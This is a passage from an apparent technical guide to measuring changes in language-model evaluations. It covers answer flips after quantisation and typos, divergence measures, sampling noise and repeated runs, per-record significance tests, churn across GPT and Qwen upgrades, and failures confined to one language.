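| Assumption | Lost | Gained | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right and wrong answers change equally often, and a third of changed wrong answers become right | 3.2 | 0.6 | −2.6 |
| Wrong answers change 2.6 times as often | 3.2 | 1.6 | −1.6 |
| Half of the changed wrong answers become right, as actually happened | 3.2 | 2.4 | −0.8 |

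The naive calculation overstates the fall in accuracy by 1.8 points. Correcting for the higher change rate of wrong answers removes 1.0 of those points if done first, as here, and 1.5 if done second. The margin explanation therefore accounts for more than half of the overstatement in either order. The rest arises because wrong answers that change switch to the right option more often than chance would suggest.

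That share was between 43% and 60% for the five models under the same 4-bit method. Dutta and colleagues point out that the remaining options are not equally likely. A model that knows something about a question often ranks the right answer second, and a small disturbance moves the second choice into first place. *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (2026) gives a similar account of AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks. Quantisation mostly made them repeat mistakes that the original models occasionally made.

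This also helps explain why gains and losses nearly cancel on questions without fixed options. On school mathematics problems, where the answer is a number, a wrong answer that changed at random would almost never become right. But the 4-bit version of Llama 2 70B corrected the original model's answer on 9.6% of the problems and got 8.7% wrong that the original had right. The original was probably close to the right solution on many of the problems that only the 4-bit version solved.

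"Nearly cancel" is a loose description even for these models. Under the 4-bit method, gains on MMLU offset 65% to 76% of losses. Under the milder 8-bit version, they offset 72% to slightly more than 100%.

The average margin is also only a rough guide to flips, which depend on how many answers are close to a tie. On a set of difficult science questions, Llama 2 7B had almost the same average margin on right answers (0.042) as on wrong ones (0.039). Its 4-bit version still switched from wrong to right on 5.0% of the questions and from right to wrong on 4.3%.

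#### Other averages and written answers

Perplexity, a common measure of how well a model predicts text, can hide changes in the same way. It depends on the average logarithm of the probabilities the model assigns to the actual words, so increases for some words offset decreases for others. Dutta and colleagues added random noise to these logarithms for Llama 2 13B. Even at the highest noise level, perplexity stayed at 5.70, but the model's first choice was correct for only 21.5% of words, down from 61.3%.

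They also tested whether flips matter for longer written answers, using 80 two-turn conversations that GPT-4 graded out of 10. The 4-bit version of Llama 2 70B scored 7.02, compared with 7.43 for the original, although its MMLU accuracy had fallen by only 0.8 points. For Llama 2 13B, the score rose from 6.52 to 6.81 despite a higher flip rate. With so few conversations and a single automated grader, this is modest evidence that flips predict worse writing.

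### Total variation and KL divergence

Counting flips ignores changes that do not alter the first choice. Two other measures compare all the probabilities. If the original model gives option i the probability pᵢ and the changed model gives it qᵢ, then

total variation = ½ × the sum of |pᵢ − qᵢ|,

KL divergence = the sum of pᵢ × ln(pᵢ / qᵢ).

Total variation is the amount of probability that moves from some options to others. KL divergence is the average log ratio of old to new probabilities, weighted by the old ones.

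Suppose a model gives three options probabilities of 50%, 40% and 10%, and quantisation changes them to 42%, 48% and 10%. The model's top choice flips, total variation is 0.08 and KL divergence is about 0.014. If the shift were twice as large, to 34%, 56% and 10%, total variation would double to 0.16, but KL divergence would roughly quadruple to 0.058. The margin between the first two options also changes in proportion to the shift, so total variation is the more natural guide to flips.

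Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, tested this on 802 compressed or otherwise perturbed copies of 19 models. The nine kinds of perturbation included quantisation, deletion of individual weights or whole layers, and random noise. Felicio ran each copy and its original on the same text and compared their top choices for the next token at every position. A flip is any difference between the two choices, whether or not either was correct.

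The ratio of flip rate to average total variation had a median of 1.05 and fell between 0.89 and 1.29 for 95% of the copies. An average total variation of 0.04 therefore means that roughly 4% of choices changed. The flip rate also followed the square root of KL divergence, but the conversion factor varied fourfold across models and texts.

Most of that variation comes from averaging. A few tokens with large changes can dominate average KL divergence even though they account for few flips. Mathematical solutions have this pattern because most tokens are nearly certain and a few are not. When Felicio compared copies of different models on different texts, the copy with more flips had the lower KL divergence in 10.8% of pairs and the lower total variation in 1.3%. When the model and text were the same, this happened with KL divergence in only 0.2% of pairs. KL divergence is therefore adequate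 for choosing between compressed versions of the same model on the same test, but risky for comparing figures from separate reports.

Felicio also proves that a first choice can change only if total variation at that point is at least half the margin. For Llama 2 70B on MMLU, at least 38% of the probability would have to move to flip an answer with the average margin for right answers, and at least 22% to flip one with the average margin for wrong answers.

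Total variation predicts flips less reliably when a change makes a model less confident without reordering its choices. In *Sirius-Tiamat*, Khan and Tiwari (2026) compressed Laya, a small model that chooses among named options. On questions like those in its training data, rounding its weights produced a median of 0.92 flips per unit of total variation, close to Felicio's figure. Deleting layers produced only 0.07, because it flattened the probabilities but left most first choices unchanged.

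### Missing accents and typing errors

The margin explanation also applies when the input changes instead of the model. In *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions*, Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested six models on French questions with missing apostrophes, missing accents or keyboard typos. They made a light and a heavy version of each question and tested the models on 3,360 questions of seven types, including reading comprehension and mathematics. The heavy version altered about 5% of words when removing apostrophes and 10% when removing accents or adding typos.

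The answers each model originally got right were sorted by margin and divided into four equal groups. For five of the six models, the group with the smallest margins contained 83% to 94% of the answers that flipped from right to wrong under heavy edits. For Gemma 3 4B, it contained 63%.

Losses exceeded gains in all 12 combinations of model and intensity. The cells below give losses and gains as percentages of all questions.

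| Model | Light edits: lost / gained | Heavy edits: lost / gained |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 2.11 / 1.34 | 3.42 / 1.64 |
| Qwen3 14B | 1.58 / 1.19 | 2.68 / 1.37 |
| Qwen3 32B | 1.55 / 1.37 | 2.35 / 1.67 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 3.51 / 2.77 | 5.30 / 3.96 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.90 / 1.73 | 3.45 / 2.29 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.99 / 1.40 | 2.68 / 2.05 |

Gains offset 64% to 91% of losses under light edits and 48% to 76% under heavy ones. Heavier edits produced less cancellation for every model except the largest Gemma. Heavy keyboard typos caused the largest falls in accuracy for all six models, from 0.9 to 4.0 points. They may have lowered accuracy more than missing apostrophes did partly because they altered more words.

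### When cancellation fails

#### Missing information

If a perturbation removes a fact that the model needs, the model has to guess. Suppose it answers 80% of four-option questions correctly before the perturbation and has to guess on all of them afterward. It will lose three quarters of its right answers, or 60% of the test, and correct a quarter of its wrong ones, or 5%, so accuracy falls to 25%.

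Yu and colleagues also tried deleting the altered French words. On average, every model favoured the right answer more strongly with the misspelled words than without them, so the misspellings still carried useful information.

Severe compression can also make a model worse at solving problems. On the school mathematics problems that Dutta and colleagues used, the 8-bit version of Cohere's Command R+ model gained 6.2% and lost 6.2%, leaving accuracy unchanged. The 4-bit version also gained 6.2% but lost 25.5%.

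#### Very high or very low accuracy

A model that gets 95% of records right has 19 right answers for every wrong one. For gains to match losses, a wrong answer would have to be 19 times as likely to become right as a right answer is to become wrong. At very low accuracy, a disturbance can produce more gains than losses because the model has few right answers to lose.

When a model scores close to what guessing would give, gains and losses can easily balance, so the balance is little evidence of robustness. Random guesses before and after a change would give equal gains and losses on average. Khan and Tiwari gave Laya 800 general-knowledge and reasoning questions unlike its training data, and it got 37% right. Rounding its weights to 4 bits changed 171 answers, of which 52 became wrong and 48 became right. The other 71 changed from one wrong option to another.

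#### A push in one direction

Cancellation also depends on the perturbation not consistently shifting answers toward right or wrong. If a perturbation makes a model refuse more questions, the extra refusals can turn right answers into wrong ones but not the reverse, because the grader marks every refusal wrong.

The evidence is mixed on whether compression tends to reduce margins. Felicio found that, for tokens whose top two choices were close, compression reduced the margin in a median of 50.4% of cases. Khan and Tiwari found that rounding lowered Laya's margins on average, by 0.43 units on a logarithmic scale at 4 bits and 1.23 at 3 bits. Felicio follows the same two choices before and after compression, while Khan and Tiwari compare the original first choice with whichever rival is strongest afterwards. Random noise is likely to raise at least one rival's score, so their measure can fall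 even when the noise is not biased towards any option.

*HiFA4* (2026) also found smaller margins after a model's attention calculations were quantised to 4 bits, on questions that the original and both quantised versions answered correctly. Accuracy on those questions was therefore unchanged, but a further disturbance might flip more of the answers. The comparison left out wrong answers, which may have moved closer to being right.

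Two disturbances of similar size can have opposite effects on accuracy. Felicio compared two ways of deleting weights from Gemma 3 4B. Both produced the same KL divergence on school mathematics and nearly the same flip rate, but one cut accuracy by 33.3 points while the other raised it by 4.8.

### What a tester can predict

Margins from the baseline run help predict which records' answers are likely to change. Khan and Tiwari compared Laya's original margins for answers that flipped and answers that did not. For 4-bit rounding, a randomly chosen flipped answer had a smaller margin than a randomly chosen unflipped one 91% of the time. This figure ranged from 72% to 99% across the methods they tested. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang also found a link between a model's uncertainty about a question and the size of the change after gibberish.

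A tester can also use margins to predict where churn will be high. Among questions like those in Laya's training data, 4% had a first choice less than 2.7 times as likely as the second, and 4-bit rounding changed 4.3% of answers. Among the 800 unfamiliar questions, those figures were 59% and 21.4%. A company whose users ask unfamiliar questions can therefore expect more changed answers than it would see in a test on familiar ones.

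The tester cannot tell from the margin which way a record will move. A near-tie may become more secure or flip, and without an answer key the tester cannot tell whether a flip would be a gain or a loss. With the key, the tester knows that a right answer can only flip to wrong, but must still run the perturbed test to find out whether it does. Some near-ties will also flip when the tester repeats the question, because many models choose their words partly at random.

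## Telling real changes from sampling noise

The main objection to counting flips is that an unchanged model also produces them, because its replies are partly random. Kübler and colleagues raise this objection to Dutta and colleagues' study of compressed models, noting that flips often occur without compression. The objection is weaker for that study's multiple-choice results, which depend on the model's most probable option rather than a random draw. In tests that grade sampled replies, randomness can account for many of the flips.

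### Flips from an unchanged model

Suppose a model has a pass probability of p on some record, and a tester asks the question twice. The chance of a right answer followed by a wrong one is p × (1 − p). The chance of a wrong answer followed by a right one is (1 − p) × p, which is the same number. The chance that the two grades differ is therefore

2p(1 − p).

If a model has a 0.8 probability of passing an item, two independent runs will differ on that item 32% of the time, with a 16% chance of a loss and a 16% chance of a gain. Because losses and gains are equally likely, two runs of an unchanged model will show many flips but almost no net change, just like a perturbation whose gains and losses cancel.

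| Pass probability | Chance that two replies get different grades |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0% |
| 99% | 2% |
| 95% | 9.5% |
| 80% | 32% |
| 50% | 50% |

For a whole test, the expected churn from noise is the average of 2p(1 − p) over all records, where p is the model's pass probability on each record. Accuracy alone does not determine it. Two runs of a model with 80% expected accuracy will differ on about 32% of records if p is 0.8 for every record, but on none if the model always passes the same 80% and always fails the rest.

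Real tests fall in between. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) found that pass probabilities tend to follow a U-shaped curve, with most records near 0 or 1. The formula for that curve implies a noise churn of a(1 − a) at accuracy a, or 16% at 80% accuracy. This is only a rule of thumb, and less random settings produce less noise.

A model's replies can vary even at a temperature of zero, when it should always choose the most probable next word. Kübler and colleagues explain that because computers round their results, (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c). The reply can therefore depend on the hardware, the software and the other requests the server is processing at the same time.

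In *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type*, Lee (2026) put 294 questions to 14 models twice under identical conditions, at temperature zero. Of the 4,116 grades, 221 (5.4%) changed between runs. Because 115 went from right to wrong and 106 from wrong to right, average accuracy fell by only 0.2 points. DeepSeek V4 Flash had 16 changes in each direction, affecting 11% of its answers, while Gemini 3.7 Flash had none. Coding questions accounted for 73 of the changes and mathematics questions for one, although the test had equal numbers of both. Testers therefore can't assume that a noise figure from one model or task applies to another.

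McNemar's test remains valid under sampling noise because random flips are as likely to be losses as gains, though they make a real fall in accuracy harder to detect. Noise does distort churn, instability and worst-tail degradation, which are above zero even when nothing has changed.

### Asking each question several times

The basic remedy is repeated sampling, as in the gibberish test. If the tester asks each question k times under each condition and the pass probability is about p on both sides, the standard error of the delta (the typical size of its random error) is

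√(2p(1 − p) / k).

If replies on both sides have an 80% chance of passing, the standard error of the difference in pass rates is 57 percentage points with one reply per side, 18 with 10 and 8 with 50. Halving the error takes four times as many replies.

An average over many records needs far less repetition. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) considers a test whose pass probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Asking each question twice reduces the variance of the average score (its squared standard error) by a third, and asking four times reduces it by half. Repetition can't reduce it by more than two thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions. When two models answer the same questions, differences in question difficulty largely cancel, so repetition helps more. For typical pairs of models on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang estimates that repetition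 lowers the smallest significant difference from 8 points to between 2 and 4.

Two runs per condition are enough to estimate how far total churn exceeds noise. If the perturbation changes a record's pass probability from p to q, a baseline reply and a perturbed reply get different grades with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). Subtract the average of the two conditions' own flip chances, 2p(1 − p) and 2q(1 − q), and what remains is

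(p − q)².

The tester can therefore estimate the average squared change in pass probability by counting churn between the conditions and subtracting the average churn between repeated runs of the same condition. The formula also shows that churn responds weakly to real changes. If a record's pass probability falls from 80% to 52%, the chance of a flip between conditions is 49%, compared with an average of 41% between repeated runs of the same condition.

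### Estimating the noise floor

The noise floor is the amount of instability or churn that random sampling alone would produce. Zhang and colleagues estimated it for their gibberish test with a bootstrap, which draws new samples from data already collected:

1. Take the 20 replies to a question from the baseline run, without any gibberish.
2. Draw 20 of them at random to serve as a mock baseline. The same reply can come up more than once.
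3. Draw ten pairs from the same 20 replies, to stand in for the answers after the ten gibberish passages.
4. Do this for every question, then calculate instability and the worst-10% loss.
5. Repeat 1,000 times and average the results.

Both sides of each mock comparison come from the same replies, so any difference between them is noise. For GPT-5.5 on MMLU-Pro, the observed instability was 4.6 points and the noise floor was 2.2. The observed worst-10% loss was 20.6 points and its noise floor was 10.6. About half of each raw figure was therefore noise, and Zhang and colleagues subtracted it before reporting their main results.

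Subtracting the noise floor removes too much when some records have really changed. Suppose random error moves every measured delta by 10 points, up or down. On an unchanged record, this adds 10 points to the absolute delta. On a record that really lost 50 points, the measured loss is 40 or 60, which averages 50, so the noise adds nothing to the average. Subtracting 10 points from both therefore understates the total change. This probably explains the implausibly low instability of gpt-oss-120b on GPQA, where the floor was 5.3.

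The bootstrap also needs plenty of baseline replies to each question. If there is only one, every draw returns that same reply and the estimated noise floor is zero.

### Picking the worst-hit records without bias

Worst-tail degradation can also overstate losses, because the tester selects the records with the largest measured losses, and some of those records rank that high only by chance. Suppose 1,000 records all have a pass probability of 0.8 on both sides of the comparison, and the tester collects 20 replies per record on each side. The 100 records with the largest measured losses will appear to have lost about 22 percentage points on average.

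To keep chance from exaggerating the worst-10% loss, the tester uses half of each record's replies to choose the worst 10% of records and the other half to measure their loss. Bad luck in the first half does not carry over to the second. Zhang and colleagues averaged over 200 random splits and used each half in both roles. For GPT-5.5 on MMLU-Pro, the worst-10% loss was 12.0 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.8 to 18.4.

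The split estimate is a little higher than the 10.0 points left after subtracting the noise floor. It was higher in 31 of the 32 combinations of model and test, as expected if subtraction removes too much. Even the split estimate is probably low, since a ranking based on half the replies will miss some of the records that were truly hit hardest. The large losses in that study, such as the split estimate of 51.8 points for Mistral Large 3 on MMLU-Pro, are therefore not products of selection.

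### Deciding whether one record changed

#### The reliable change index

Clinical psychologists have a similar problem when a patient's depression score falls after therapy, because the fall could be measurement error. They usually check with the reliable change index, which divides the change by the standard error of the difference between two scores. A result above 1.96 or below −1.96 counts as a reliable change, and chance alone should produce one 5% of the time.

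Cacioli adapted the index to language models by treating each record as a patient. The calculation starts with reliability, r, which measures how closely pass rates from one half of the replies agree with those from the other half across all records. For each model,

standard error = SD × √(1 − r),

where SD is the spread of pass rates across records. The index for a record is then its change in pass rate divided by √(SE₁² + SE₂²), which combines the standard errors of the two models. For the two Llama versions in Cacioli's study, this denominator was 0.085, so any change above 0.167 counted as reliable. With ten replies per side, that means a difference of at least two right answers.

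The weakness is that every record gets the same standard error, even though a question that a model always answers correctly has no sampling noise and one that it answers correctly 80% of the time has a lot. At 80%, two sets of ten replies will differ by two or more right answers 39% of the time even if the record has not changed. False alarms are also a known problem in psychology. Ferrer-Urbina, Pardo and colleagues (2023), in *Comparison of false positive and false negative rates of two indices*, cite simulations with normally distributed scores in which the index's false-positive rate reached 34%, and suggest that overestimated reliability is part of the cause.

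#### One record with 50 replies per side

Xu and Wu used a stricter procedure based on each record's own counts. For example, if a model answers a record correctly in 40 of 50 baseline replies and 26 of 50 replies after a change, its pass rate falls from 80% to 52%. The difference is −28 points, with an approximate 95% confidence interval from −46 to −10.

Fisher's exact test gives the probability of such a split arising by chance. If all 100 replies, 66 right and 34 wrong, were dealt at random into two sets of 50, a split at least as uneven as 40 right answers in one set and 26 in the other would occur in 0.57% of deals, so the p-value is 0.0057.

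That would be convincing for a single record, but a tester with 500 records runs 500 tests. If nothing had changed, a cutoff of 0.05 could flag up to 25 records on average. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controls the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false alarms among the flagged records. The tester sorts the records by p-value, smallest first, and finds the last one whose p-value is no larger than 0.05 × its rank / 500. That record and all those before it count as significant. When Xu and Wu compared GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.5 on 500 exam questions, 68 records passed, which implies a cutoff of 0.05 × 68 / 500, or 0.0068, so the example record would just pass.

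Xu and Wu also required a minimum effect of 20 points, to leave out changes that are real but small. The following records show how the two conditions work together, assuming the same cutoff:

| Right at baseline | Right after | Delta | p-value | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 of 50 | 26 of 50 | −28 | 0.0057 | Reliably worse |
| 40 of 50 | 30 of 50 | −20 | 0.049 | Inconclusive, p-value too high |
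| 50 of 50 | 42 of 50 | −16 | 0.0058 | Inconclusive, effect too small |

A record counts as practically equivalent only if its whole confidence interval lies within 20 points of zero.

Comparing a single reply per side would give little evidence about the first record. The comparison would have a 38% chance of showing a loss, a 10% chance of showing a gain, and a 51% chance of showing no change in grade.

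#### Checking the whole procedure

A permutation null estimates how many changes the complete procedure would report if the two versions were identical. Xu and Wu pooled the 100 replies for each record, assigned the version labels at random and reran every step, repeating this 1,000 times. In all nine comparisons, the share of reliable changes was zero in at least 95% of the shuffles.

This is a useful check for programming errors, but the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure almost guarantees the result. When no record has changed, it flags one or more records at most 5% of the time. When some records have changed, it can still flag others that haven't. Up to 5% of the 457 reliable changes Xu and Wu found, or about 23, could be spurious.

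#### Answers without a right-or-wrong grade

*Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) proposes a permutation test for free text. The tester collects several replies to the original prompt and several to the altered one, then compares how similar the original replies are to each other with how similar they are to the replies to the altered prompt. Shuffling the replies between the two groups shows how large a difference chance would produce. In trials on eight mostly small, older models, with false positives limited to 5%, the test detected only between 2% and 23% of the changes that should have had an effect.

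### Two upgrades of small models

Besides the two Llama versions, Cacioli compared Qwen 2.5 with Qwen 3, a model of similar size. The 2,000 questions came from MMLU-Pro, with 500 each from physics, law, psychology and economics. Changes exceeded the index's threshold on 21.3% of records for Llama and 28.0% for Qwen. For Qwen, 15.3% of records improved and 12.7% deteriorated, while average accuracy rose by 2.8 points.

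The two model families got worse in different subjects. Llama 3.1 improved in economics, law and psychology, but in physics only about two questions improved for every three that got worse. Qwen 3 improved in economics, psychology and physics but got worse in law. Records with low baseline scores mostly improved and those with high baseline scores mostly got worse, which is partly inevitable at the ends of the scale. Cacioli argues that this effect alone would not produce opposite results in different subjects.

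Cacioli also compared the Llama results for 1,997 of the questions with single replies at temperature zero. The single replies showed no flip in 179 (42%) of the 425 records that had changed reliably. They showed a flip in 329 records, but 83 of those (25%) had no reliable change. The paper's abstract describes these 83 as 25% of unchanged records, but they are 25% of the records that flipped and only about 5% of the unchanged ones.

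#### How well the results hold up

The paper also reports much higher churn for a subset of records. Cacioli excluded records on which both versions scored either 0% or 100%, which removed 52.4% of records for Llama and 67.4% for Qwen. Churn among the remaining Qwen records was 85.9%. Most of the excluded records had stayed the same, so this figure is a poor guide to churn across the whole benchmark.

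The paper gives two conflicting figures for Llama's churn on the subset, 44.7% in a table and 62.1% in the text. The first corresponds to 426 records, which matches the 21.3% given for the full test. The second corresponds to 591 records, which would be 29.6% of the full test. The data are public, so a recount could show which figure is correct.

The discrepancy affects the comparison with the permutation null. The number of improved or deteriorated Llama records exceeded 229 in only 5% of Cacioli's shuffles. The paper reports 321 improvements and 270 deteriorations, both above that level, but the full-test percentages imply only about 220 and 206, both below it.

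Qwen's 306 improvements exceeded their threshold of 299 and its 254 deteriorations did not, but this does not show that the deteriorations were noise. The threshold is almost exactly what results from keeping all 560 changed records and tossing a coin for the direction of each. Cacioli apparently moved each record's ten replies as a block, which leaves the size of every change intact. Such a test can show that improvements outnumber deteriorations, but not that either are real. The two counts could never both exceed 299, because they add up to 560.

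The size of the changes is better evidence. About 472 of the Qwen records shifted by 40 points or more. Even if every record had a pass probability of 50%, where noise is greatest, chance would produce about 230 shifts that large, half of them losses. Since only 306 records improved, at least 166 of the large shifts must have been losses. Substantial gains and losses therefore occurred, but the exact churn rates depend on a threshold that counts too much noise as change.

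### Three upgrades of GPT models

Xu and Wu's study of GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol provides firmer evidence because it used 50 replies per question and Fisher's test instead of a common standard error. Its 900 questions were 500 graduate-level exam questions from SuperGPQA, 100 olympiad problems from Omni-MATH and 300 instruction-following prompts from IFBench. Only the model name differed between requests. The shares below are percentages of records, and the remaining records were practically equivalent.

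| Upgrade | Test | Mean change (points) | Reliably better | Reliably worse | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | SuperGPQA | +2.3 | 8.2 | 5.0 | 9.8 |
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | Omni-MATH | +7.3 | 17.0 | 6.0 | 18.0 |
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | IFBench | +1.9 | 11.3 | 8.3 | 24.7 |
| GPT-5.5 to Sol | SuperGPQA | +1.4 | 7.6 | 4.4 | 7.6 |
| GPT-5.5 to Sol | Omni-MATH | −4.1 | 9.0 | 15.0 | 9.0 |
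| GPT-5.5 to Sol | IFBench | −3.9 | 6.7 | 13.3 | 23.0 |
| GPT-5.4 to Sol | SuperGPQA | +3.8 | 10.8 | 4.8 | 7.6 |
| GPT-5.4 to Sol | Omni-MATH | +3.2 | 10.0 | 5.0 | 15.0 |
| GPT-5.4 to Sol | IFBench | −2.0 | 10.7 | 13.3 | 21.7 |

In the six comparisons where the average rose, 4.4% to 8.3% of records got reliably worse. A company that checked only the average would have accepted all six upgrades. All nine comparisons show both gains and losses, whether the minimum effect is set at 10, 15, 20 or 25 points. Some IFBench losses reflect stricter demands on format than on content.

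Xu and Wu chose tests on which these models' scores could still rise or fall. They asked each model 30 questions from each of 11 candidate tests, repeating each question ten times, and counted the questions that at least one model got right between 10% and 90% of the time. Such questions made up 43% of the sample from SuperGPQA, 57% from IFBench and 70% from Omni-MATH. Xu and Wu rejected MMLU-Pro, where the share was 7%. The shares in the table therefore describe tests that are informative for these models. A company whose requests are nearly all easy for both versions is likely to see fewer changes.

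The order of collection adds another uncertainty, because Xu and Wu finished all the questions for one model before starting the next, over two weeks. If the service changed in that time, the effect would be counted as a difference between models. Repeating some GPT-5.4 questions at the end would have revealed such a change, which shuffling the labels cannot do.

They also drew one of the 50 replies per side at random to see what a single run would have shown. Over the nine comparisons, 396 of 2,700 grades flipped, or 14.7%, which is close to the 16.9% that had changed reliably. A single run can give a plausible churn rate like this and still misidentify many of the records affected. Of the 457 reliable changes, 232 showed no flip and 18 showed a flip in the wrong direction, and nearly half of the flips did not correspond to a reliable change in the same direction.

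### Choosing between 1, 10 and 50 replies

The main argument against repetition is its cost. The table below estimates the cost of testing GPT-5.6 Sol on Xu and Wu's 900 questions, before and after a perturbation. It uses their average reply lengths and the prices Lee lists for August 2026 ($5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens). The last two columns are for a record with a baseline pass rate of 80%.

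| Replies per side | Total replies | Approximate cost | Standard error of a delta | Smallest significant fall (p below 0.05) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,800 | $65 | 57 points | None |
| 10 | 18,000 | $650 | 18 points | 60 points |
| 50 | 90,000 | $3,300 | 8 points | 20 points |

The last column is not adjusted for testing many records at once. At the cutoff of 0.0068 from the earlier example, the smallest significant fall would be 70 points with 10 replies and 28 points with 50.

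One reply per side is enough if the only question is whether average accuracy changed, and extra money is often better spent on more records than on more replies. A claim about churn requires at least a second baseline run, and the tester should publish the churn between the two baseline runs next to the churn after the perturbation.

Ten replies per side are reasonable for estimating instability or worst-tail degradation over several hundred records, if the analysis uses a noise floor and split samples. They can identify individual records that changed only if the change is very large. Cacioli recommends at least three replies as a low-cost alternative to single runs. That improves the averages, but three replies per side are too few for Fisher's test to detect a change in a single record, since even a fall from three right answers to none has a p-value of 0.10.

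When there are few replies, a hierarchical statistical model can estimate each record's pass probability partly from the results on other records. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) offers one such method, HiBayES, for evaluations with little data.

A tester who needs a list of the records that got worse should plan on about 50 replies per side, but not necessarily for every record. The tester could collect ten replies per side for all 900 records, then 50 new ones per side for the most suspicious fifth, which takes 36,000 replies instead of 90,000. The tester should judge the suspicious records only by the new replies, because those records were selected for their bad results in the first round. Alternating baseline and perturbed requests, instead of finishing one condition first, also keeps changes in the service from looking like effects of the perturbation.

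## Finding failures confined to one language

Suppose a company tests a new model version in ten languages. Accuracy rises by 2 points in nine of them and falls by 30 points in the tenth. With equal weights, the mean delta is

(9 × 2 − 30) / 10 = −1.2,

which looks like a slight decline. If only 2% of the company's requests are in the tenth language, the mean weighted by traffic is

0.98 × 2 − 0.02 × 30 = +1.36,

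which looks like an improvement. It would stay positive until the tenth language reached 6.25% of traffic. The right weights depend on what the average is for, but neither average reveals that the model has become much worse in one language. Low traffic is also a poor reason to ignore the failure, because people may rarely use a product that already works badly in their language.

### Comparing the same records in each language

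To find a failure confined to one language, the tester needs parallel records, which are the same questions in every language, with the versions of each question linked by a shared identifier. If the German questions were easier than the Korean ones, a lower score in Korean could mean either that the model is weaker in Korean or that the Korean questions were harder.

A question's delta depends on the change under test. If the change is the language itself, the delta is the question's score in Korean, say, minus its score in English. A bad translation can then lower the Korean score relative to English. If the change is a new version or a compressed model, the tester calculates deltas within each language and then compares the languages. Translation errors matter less in this case because the old and new versions answer the same badly translated question.

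The tester then reports the mean delta for each language, with the lowest next to the overall mean. If there are many languages with few records each, the lowest mean will look bad partly by chance.

The tester should also count the kinds of failure separately. The table shows how 100 replies in the tenth language might have changed:

| Reply | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 80 | 50 |
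| Wrong answer | 18 | 20 |
| Refusal | 1 | 3 |
| Reply in another language | 1 | 27 |

Replies in another language account for 26 of the 30 lost points. The company might be able to fix that with a clearer instruction, whereas 26 more wrong answers would be a reason to keep the old version. Some products also need a particular script. *MTVA-Bench* (Mishra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), a test of the language models inside telephone agents, requires replies to use both the specified language and script.

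Running every record in every language requires many runs, so testers often use a small subset. Wei (2026) found in *Beyond Scores and Rankings* that the selection methods that best preserve model rankings are not necessarily the best at revealing each model's weak capabilities. A subset that reproduces the overall score can therefore miss a failing language.

### Printing the lowest language beside the mean

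Nemecek, Zafar and colleagues (2026) show how to report such results in *Auditing Cross-Lingual Fairness in Language Model Watermarking*. They tested six watermarks on three models in eleven languages. A watermark is a statistical pattern that a model hides in its text so that a detector can recognise the text as machine-made. In the part shown below, the models continued the same sentences in each language, producing 500 watermarked texts per language. The figures are the percentages of these texts that the detector caught.

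| Watermark and model | Mean | Lowest language | Languages below 80% of the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| KGW, Mistral | 99.2 | 97.8 | 0 |
| DIP, Qwen | 93.1 | 79.8 | 0 |
| Unigram, Qwen | 89.8 | 72.2 | 2 |
| Unigram, Mistral | 86.8 | 63.8 | 3 |
| XSIR, Gemma | 76.6 | 58.8 | 4 |
| XSIR, Qwen | 21.5 | 5.0 | 10 |

The last column compares each language with the best one, which need not be English, to show whether one language is weak or several are. For XSIR on Qwen, the detector caught 82% of the Hindi texts and 17% of the English ones, so a tester who used English as the standard would have missed that English was failing too.

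That row also shows that the effect of a test setting can be mistaken for a failure of the watermark. The detector flags a text if its score exceeds a cutoff, and Nemecek and colleagues used one cutoff for all languages. In the XSIR and Qwen case, a watermarked text outscored an unwatermarked one 97.8% of the time on average, so the watermark was present. Using a separate cutoff for each language raised the mean detection rate from 21.5% to 79.4%. Anyone using the shared cutoff would still miss most watermarked texts, but could fix much of the problem by changing the cutoff instead of the watermark.

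They also ran language-identification software on every text to find those that had drifted from the requested language into another. Their main results include these texts too, so failures aren't discarded.

### Gaps that the test creates

Poor translation can make a model look weak in a language. Borgersen and Goodwin (2025), in *English K_Quantization of LLMs Does Not Disproportionately Diminish Multilingual Performance*, describe a question asking when "ku" last won the championship. In English, a Llama model correctly took "ku" to mean the University of Kansas basketball team. It failed on the Norwegian version, which lacked the English wording as a clue to the American context.

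Even a perfectly translated question can require knowledge that is common in one country and rare in another. *Global MMLU* (Singh, 2025) extended the MMLU exam to 42 languages and labelled the questions that depend on a particular culture. Models ranked differently on these culturally sensitive questions than on the full exam. A tester can use such labels to check whether a gap between languages persists on the other questions.

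Questions written in the target language avoid both problems. Slator's *What AI Translation Can Do to Improve Multilingual LLM Evaluation* describes Alibaba research in which results on such tests agreed more closely with human judgements than results on translated tests did. But native questions have no English counterparts, so the tester can't compare results question by question. A reasonable compromise is to use translated questions to measure the deltas and a smaller set of native questions to check any language that appears to fail.

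The grader may also be less accurate in some languages. Suppose a model answers 80% of questions correctly in both English and Korean. If an automated grader wrongly rejects 5% of the correct English answers and 15% of the correct Korean ones, the model will appear to score 76% in English and 68% in Korean.

To guard against this, Ray, dos Santos Paiva and colleagues (2026) compared the automated graders in *τ-Multilingual*, a test of voice agents, with human judgements in each language. They checked the grader for naturalness of speech on about 60 examples per language. Its agreement with humans about which replies were faulty, on a scale where 100% is perfect, was 97.9% in Spanish but only 81.4% in Hindi. Both scores passed the study's minimum of 80%, but the researchers still chose not to rank the languages by naturalness.

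### Voice agents from German to Japanese

Voice agents are AI systems that handle spoken conversations, such as calls to a company's help line. Hugging Face's *A New Framework for Evaluating Voice Agents (EVA)* (2026) explains the two scores that EVA-Bench gives them. Accuracy covers whether the agent completes the caller's task correctly and faithfully, and conversational experience covers whether it speaks naturally and concisely.

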